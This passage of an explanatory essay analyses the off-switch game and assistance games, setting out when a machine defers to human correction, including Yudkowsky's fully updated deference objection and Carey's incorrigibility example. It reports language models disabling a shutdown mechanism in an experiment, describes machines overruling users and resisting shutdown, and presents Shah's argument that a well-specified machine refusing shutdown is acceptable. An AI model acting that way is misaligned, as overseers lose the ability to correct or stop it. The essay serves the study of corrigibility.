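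Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Suppose Alice would value one of ten hotels at 60 and the others at −40. An assistant that has used the evidence well proposes the right hotel, and she gets 60. One that ignores the evidence proposes a hotel at random, and she refuses nine times out of ten, so she gets 6 on average. Both assistants defer to her completely, but the second is worth a tenth as much to her. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the person did best when the machine was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened the machine's incentive to wait but lowered the value of its help, and the loss was steeper when the machine had more options.

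Overruling a person is not always a failure. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Smitha Milli, Russell and others showing that, when people err, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every instruction. This is plainly true for the toddler. But a machine with a bad model of its user would also overrule them, just as confidently.

### How few mistakes it takes

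Neth changes the hotel example so the value runs from −10 to 90. The assistant is now 90 per cent sure Alice will like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answers are always right.

Suppose there is a probability ε that the answer is wrong, perhaps because the assistant mishears or because Alice is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, this falls below 40 and the assistant books without asking. The same calculation for Russell's original example gives a limit of about 31 per cent, so the assistant's confidence is what makes deference fragile. Neth points out that, for any error rate above zero, a confident enough machine will not ask.

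The 1.2 per cent figure is based on the assumption that Alice is as likely to be wrong about a wonderful hotel as about a borderline one. If she errs mostly on close calls, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, her mistakes do less harm. The assistant would then keep asking her until her error rate reached about 8 per cent.

Repeating the question can also help. If Alice gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, the assistant has no reason to ask her just once. But if it could ask three times and follow the majority, and her mistakes were independent, the error rate would fall to 0.7 per cent. Asking would then bring a gain, but only of 0.2, so the three questions would have to be very little trouble. Repetition also doesn't correct a misunderstanding that affects all three answers.

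Neth's larger complaint is that once people's answers can mislead the machine, its deference depends on its prior. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the machine would defer anyway. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. The plan might be worth 100 if people don't mind the colour and −5,000 if they do. A machine that gives the bad outcome a probability of 1 per cent will ask as long as the error rate in people's answers is below about 34 per cent. At a probability of 0.01 per cent, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. Neth suspects that getting the prior right is as hard as writing down the right objective.

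These numbers support Neth's argument, but they also give designers a goal, which is to build machines that take rare disasters seriously. Such a machine has a strong reason to ask people about drastic plans, even when their answers are unreliable.

Neth also argues that some rational machines would not value information. The theorem about free information assumes that the machine maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down information because evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow that it might update badly, which can make it rational to turn down free information. One reply is that designers should not build machines that give extra weight to the worst case. Neth answers that many people are cautious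 in this way and may want their machines to be cautious too.

This objection has little force against the original game. If Alice never errs, asking her leads to the better choice between booking and not booking, whatever the hotel is worth, so even a very cautious machine should ask. The assistant doesn't have to update anything either, since it only carries out her decision. The objection matters more once answers can be wrong or the machine doesn't have to follow them.

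### When each side knows something the other doesn't

So far the person has known everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

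| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has written. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the person refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The four results are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75. The best joint plan therefore has the assistant bypass the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

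If the assistant can tell the person which code it has written, it can always ask, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But the longer version, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), proves that when communication is limited, adding one possible message can take an assistant from always asking to almost never asking. The extra message makes a better joint plan possible, and that plan may require the assistant to act without asking. Giving the person more information can also make the assistant ask less often.

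These plans by definition give the players the highest expected payoff, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out things people care about. In the file example, the function gives no weight to being asked before a program changes your computer. If people care about that, the designers have left something out of the objective, which is the problem Russell's approach was meant to avoid. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

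### Learning from choices, and options that people can't compare

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add to the original game a description of how the machine arrives at its belief. A person sends the machine a set of choices, such as which of two risottos they prefer. The machine uses these choices to estimate the person's utility function, and then acts, does nothing or defers. If the person is fully rational, deferring is never worse than acting or doing nothing. If the person sometimes errs, a machine with no uncertainty never does best by deferring. Whether an uncertain machine defers depends on the numbers.

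Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which machines learned from 30 imperfect choices. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Three machines that tracked their uncertainty in different ways sometimes did, and they made similar decisions, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was enough. These results agree with the earlier mathematical proof. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid neural networks that give no measure of uncertainty. The same concern applies to any system that outputs only a single estimate, whether or not it is a neural network.

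If each message leaves the person worse off, a machine that is certain of that person's preferences will never defer, even if the person makes no mistakes. In Neth's version of the hotel example, the assistant books without asking if an interruption would leave Alice worse off by more than 0.5. People who want machines to defer therefore have to be willing to answer questions.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three authors, considers options that people can't rank. Someone forced to choose between two such options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. To the machine, this inconsistency looks like error, which weakens its reason to defer. Methods such as RLHF usually force raters to choose. The paper proposes letting people answer that they can't compare the options, and letting the machine represent that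 gap in their preferences.

The paper also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told language models that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. These models weren't built to play an assistance game, so the experiment is evidence that the problem is real but doesn't test Russell's solution.

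Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority. The machine would compare options first by whether they obey the instruction and consider the task only to break ties, so no amount of success at the task could outweigh disobedience. This would deal with the cases Neth describes, but deference would no longer follow from uncertainty. A car built this way would also stop when a toddler told it to, unless its designers had specified whose instructions count.

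*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defends a view closer to Russell's. It responds to theorems suggesting that useful machines will often try to influence whether anyone presses their shutdown button. Those theorems concern what a machine prefers before anyone asks it to stop. A request to stop is credible evidence about what people want, so a machine that cares about human preferences should view shutdown differently after hearing it. This seems right, but it assumes that designers have already made the machine care about those preferences, which is Russell's first principle.

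### Questions people can't answer

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, raises a different worry, that a far more capable machine might think about the world in terms people can't follow. Even if it wanted their opinion, they might understand too little to give a useful one. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog that has never been abroad whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but that doesn't help much in choosing a country, and even after the move it would barely understand what had happened. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues more generally that a superintelligent machine would be hard to give sensible instructions to.

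If people's answers hardly depend on what a plan is really worth to them, the sensitivity term in Theorem 2 is close to zero. The machine then has no reason to wait and let anyone switch it off, just as it has none with the toddler.

Some people think that humans can understand anything, given enough time and a good explanation. If they are right, a machine could explain its plan fully, and Garber and colleagues' result on complete communication would apply. Conitzer doubts that humans can understand everything, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively.

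Defenders of the model can also reply that people don't need to understand a plan to have preferences about its results. A machine could ask about things they do understand, such as whether they would accept an orange sky, and work out the rest. That would preserve Russell's third principle but make the off-switch less important, because safety would depend on the machine's inferences and not on anyone's veto. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, a machine that can't get a useful answer falls back on its own average estimate of the plan's value. It acts if the estimate is positive and switches itself off if it is negative. For plans that nobody else can judge, people's safety would depend on how much weight the machine's prior gives to serious harm.

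## What happens when the machine has finished learning

In the off-switch game, a machine waits for a person's decision because it may learn something from it about what the person wants. This reason weakens as the machine learns more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based an objection to the whole approach on this in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. He argues that once a machine has "fully updated", meaning that it has learned all it expects to learn, it will act on its best estimate of people's preferences and resist anyone who tries to correct it.

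### How certainty removes the reason to wait

In Theorem 2, the variance of the machine's belief multiplies the only term that favours waiting. As the machine learns, the variance shrinks towards zero, and so does that term. This leaves only −|μ| × Pr(C), the average loss from random corrections, which is never positive.

In the earlier table, an action had a mean value of 10 and the person's error had a spread of 40. The machine's incentive to wait was 2.83 when its belief had a spread of 30. The person's judgement stays just as good as the machine learns, but the incentive falls to zero when the belief's spread narrows to about 22, and to −4.01 when the machine is certain.

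Suppose the hotel assistant has become sure that a booking is worth 40 to Alice, who gives the wrong answer with probability e. Booking at once is worth 40, while asking is worth 40(1 − e), which is 38 if she errs 5 per cent of the time. The assistant does better by not asking, however rare her mistakes are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if a machine is certain what an action is worth, asking first is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

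They also point out that knowing someone's preferences is different from knowing what an action is worth to them. An assistant could know Alice's tastes perfectly but not know that the hotel flooded last night. It would still have a reason to ask her, provided it realized she might know something it didn't.

### Learning first and deferring never

Yudkowsky argues that a machine may resist correction long before it has finished learning. He imagines a machine that considers three utility functions possible and starts to pursue one. When its programmers reach for the off-switch, it infers that this one is wrong and that the other two are now equally likely.

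Suppose the machine could achieve 100 by pursuing the right function and nothing by pursuing the wrong one, so that guessing is worth 50. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they really want and achieve 60. The machine therefore prefers shutting down to guessing, even though people are less capable than it is. Yudkowsky grants this. But the machine may also be able to avoid the shutdown, find out which function is right and then pursue it, which is worth 100, so it has a reason to resist being shut down.

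Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded this limitation. In Russell's original hotel example, if Alice errs 10 per cent of the time, asking her is worth 15.4, while reading her old reviews and deciding without her is worth 18.

Yudkowsky thinks it would be self-defeating to fix this by making the machine believe that it can't learn what people want by watching them. The machine defers only if it believes that people's choices reflect the right utility function, and if they do, it can learn from those choices. Uncertainty that nothing could resolve wouldn't help either, since, as Russell concedes, it amounts to a fixed objective. The machine would also resist changes to its prior, just as a machine with a fixed objective resists changes to that objective.

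Yudkowsky wants a machine that expects its own reasoning about people's preferences to go wrong, even after allowing for such errors. He compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. He offers the comparison as a direction for research and has no solution.

### When the machine is right and when it is wrong

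Whether any of this is bad for people depends on what the machine has learned. If the booking really is worth 40 to Alice and she refuses it by mistake, an assistant that books anyway leaves her better off.

Complete knowledge can even make a machine shut down reliably. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. The machine must know what the person wants and what the person has observed, it must be able to carry out the shutdown, and the person must never request one needlessly, which is hard for real people to manage. Under these conditions, a request proves that stopping is better.

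Now suppose that Alice would hate the hotel, but the assistant's prior gave this zero probability. The assistant can only treat her refusal as a mistake, and no number of refusals will change its estimate. Suppose instead that it began with a one-in-a-million probability that she dislikes the hotel. If she errs 5 per cent of the time, a refusal is 19 times as likely if she dislikes the hotel as if she likes it, so five independent refusals would raise that probability to about 71 per cent.

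The assistant that began at zero would overrule Alice, and would be as confident that it was helping her as an assistant that had correctly learned she would like the hotel. Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives an extreme example. A machine believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is uncertain only about the colour. It asks people for their favourite colour, and once it learns that the answer is red, it no longer needs them.

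### A wrong sign and a missing feature

A much smaller flaw can have the same effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which it is and advises the machine. A correctly built machine follows the advice. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which makes the machine mistake the −50 for +54. With that error, the machine expects the risky action to be worth at least 2 and takes it whatever the person advises.

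This mistake does harm in only 5 per cent of games, but averaged over all games, it loses 2.5 while the other games gain 1.45, so the person would be better off without the machine. Adding an off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores the shutdown command too. If programmers hard-code obedience to that command, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any machine that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average.

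Even that protection fails if the machine can find a way around the switch. Carey considers rewarding the machine for shutting down, but a large reward makes even a properly working machine shut down. A reward that only compensates the machine for shutting down works if avoiding the switch takes some effort, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit. Carey concludes that machines need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong.

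Carey chose the numbers to make a point, so the game isn't evidence of how common such errors are. But the off-switch theorems don't cover cases where designers have made a mistake, which are the main reason people want an off-switch.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a longer game, in which a person orders one of ten actions each round and a robot decides whether to obey. The actions differ in ten features, and the robot uses the orders to estimate how much the person cares about each feature. The simulated person sometimes gives a poor order. As the robot learned, it obeyed less and less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It served the person better than a robot that always obeyed.

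When the robot's list of features was incomplete, however, it disobeyed too often, and the person could end up worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. Suppose an assistant compares hotels only by price and distance. Alice can choose a cheap hotel nearby, an expensive one far away, or one exactly halfway between them in both price and distance. She picks the middle hotel because it is quiet. No weighting of price and distance makes that hotel the single best choice, so the assistant treats her order as a mistake however often she repeats it.

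Irrelevant extra features did much less harm than missing ones. They made the robot more obedient, but it still eventually did better than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether the orders fit its model. If they don't, the robot goes on obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm otherwise.

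Carey found a gap in this check. If the robot represents a good action and a harmful one as the same action, it will appear to predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial, and may then do the harmful thing every time. The trial catches a bad model of preferences only if the robot understands what it is being told to do.

### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

A complete list of features still wouldn't guarantee that a machine learns the right preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't reveal what they want. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns preferences into actions, biases included. A machine can observe only the actions, and any reward function fits them if the planner is strange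 enough.

The coffee drinker described earlier values coffee at 2 and tea at 0, and picks coffee 88 per cent of the time. Someone who values tea at 2 and coffee at 0, but who tends to choose against their own preferences to the same degree, would also pick coffee 88 per cent of the time. A machine that starts with even odds on the two explanations will still have even odds after observing a thousand choices.

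When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the preferences and the planner takes only two minus signs, so an explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. An even simpler explanation is that the person wants nothing and follows fixed habits.

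They also argue, but do not claim to prove, that the realistic explanation is long because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would also have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Designers therefore have to supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People already share many of these, which is why they often agree about who is behaving irrationally. Observing a person's thought process might also help. Suppose Alice matches Bob's bet at poker. She may think she has the better cards and want his money, or she may think he has the better cards and want to flatter him by losing. If we could see that she was calculating odds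 from the cards and not reading Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would still be assuming that we had interpreted her thoughts correctly.

Asking people what they want doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because answers are behaviour too, and a machine has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That modest assumption rules out the tea lover who always chooses badly, but it doesn't settle whether a smoker's next cigarette reflects a preference or an addiction. Russell's third principle can make behaviour the source of evidence about preferences, but the rules for interpreting that evidence have to come partly from something other than behaviour.

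### Whether a finished machine needs an off-switch

Rohin Shah accepts that a machine in an assistance game might refuse to be turned off, and he doesn't mind as long as its designers specified the game correctly. He argues that even parents wholly devoted to their toddler wouldn't kill themselves if the toddler furiously wished them dead. He also expects such a machine to learn for a very long time before acting on a fixed estimate. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand years on one fact would take only a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome.

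This is a good answer for a machine that has learned the right preferences. Shah concedes that nobody knows how to specify the game correctly, and that a slightly wrong model of human behaviour might lead to catastrophe. He doubts that such a mistake would easily produce a machine that approves of murder, because so much evidence shows that people don't want to be murdered. That seems right, but people's everyday behaviour gives much less evidence about how they would rank unfamiliar futures. Shah replies that people can also say what they think of those futures.

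Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the off-switch paper, took a similar view in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He agreed that a machine wouldn't need an off-switch if it had really resolved its uncertainty, but doubted that it would ever finish learning. People's preferences drift, and working out what they want takes effort, so even an ideal partnership would leave some preferences unknown.

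A little remaining uncertainty isn't enough, though. In the example at the start of this section, the machine stops waiting when the spread of its belief falls below 22, well before it is certain. Drift would have to keep the spread above 22, and the designers would have to include drift in the machine's model.

Hadfield-Menell advised matching a machine's independence to how well its designers have identified the features that matter. A self-driving car may have enough information to decide when to defer. Where designers are less sure, he favours having the machine simply obey for a long initial period. He also said that it is "probably a mistake" to build systems that become fully rational in the limit. That view is hard to reconcile with Russell's method of proof, which assumes that the machine solves its problem arbitrarily well.

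In replies published in Astral Codex Ten, Russell says he thinks the objection rests on a misunderstanding of his proposal, because a machine could become certain of terrible preferences only if its prior had ruled out everything else. He expects a machine with a weak prior to act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen while it is still uncertain. Acting on the average of the remaining possibilities might still be disastrous. Alexander concluded that the dispute depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

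Russell also argued that a machine that stays on only to observe does no damage if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If it isn't, the machine has an incentive to ask first. But the hotel assistant can read Alice's reviews without harming anyone. The danger comes later, when it makes a booking and no longer has an incentive to ask her.

Russell also replies that if the machine's final estimate is only 0.1 per cent off, in the sense that people get 99.9 per cent of the best possible outcome, they are probably still far better off than without its help. This is true, but it assumes that a small error in the estimate causes a small loss. An assistant could score 999 out of 1,000 hotels correctly and wildly overrate the last, which is dangerous. It would then send Alice to that one, because it picks the hotel with the highest score.

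A broad prior helps by keeping the machine from ruling out the truth, and Milli and colleagues' results suggest that it also makes a machine err towards obedience. But Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable, so real machines would rely on shortcuts that could contain errors. A prior broad enough to include everything also includes the opposite of what people want, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that a machine could never rule out that possibility from human behaviour alone.

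Russell may accept part of this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who discussed it with him, understood him to think that inferring preferences might be very hard in the limit, but that cognitive science could keep up with AI well enough for each generation of machines. The approach would then be a series of adequate approximations, each of which people would need to be able to replace. Yudkowsky objects that a machine won't let people replace it merely because it began uncertain about their preferences.

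Other researchers are looking for ways to make machines accept shutdown whatever the machines believe about people's preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes a reward function that trains agents to pursue goals effectively however long they run, but to choose at random between longer and shorter runs. An agent that has no preference about how long it runs should have no reason to resist being switched off. Simple agents in grid worlds learned to behave this way, which is early evidence that the method could work for more advanced ones.
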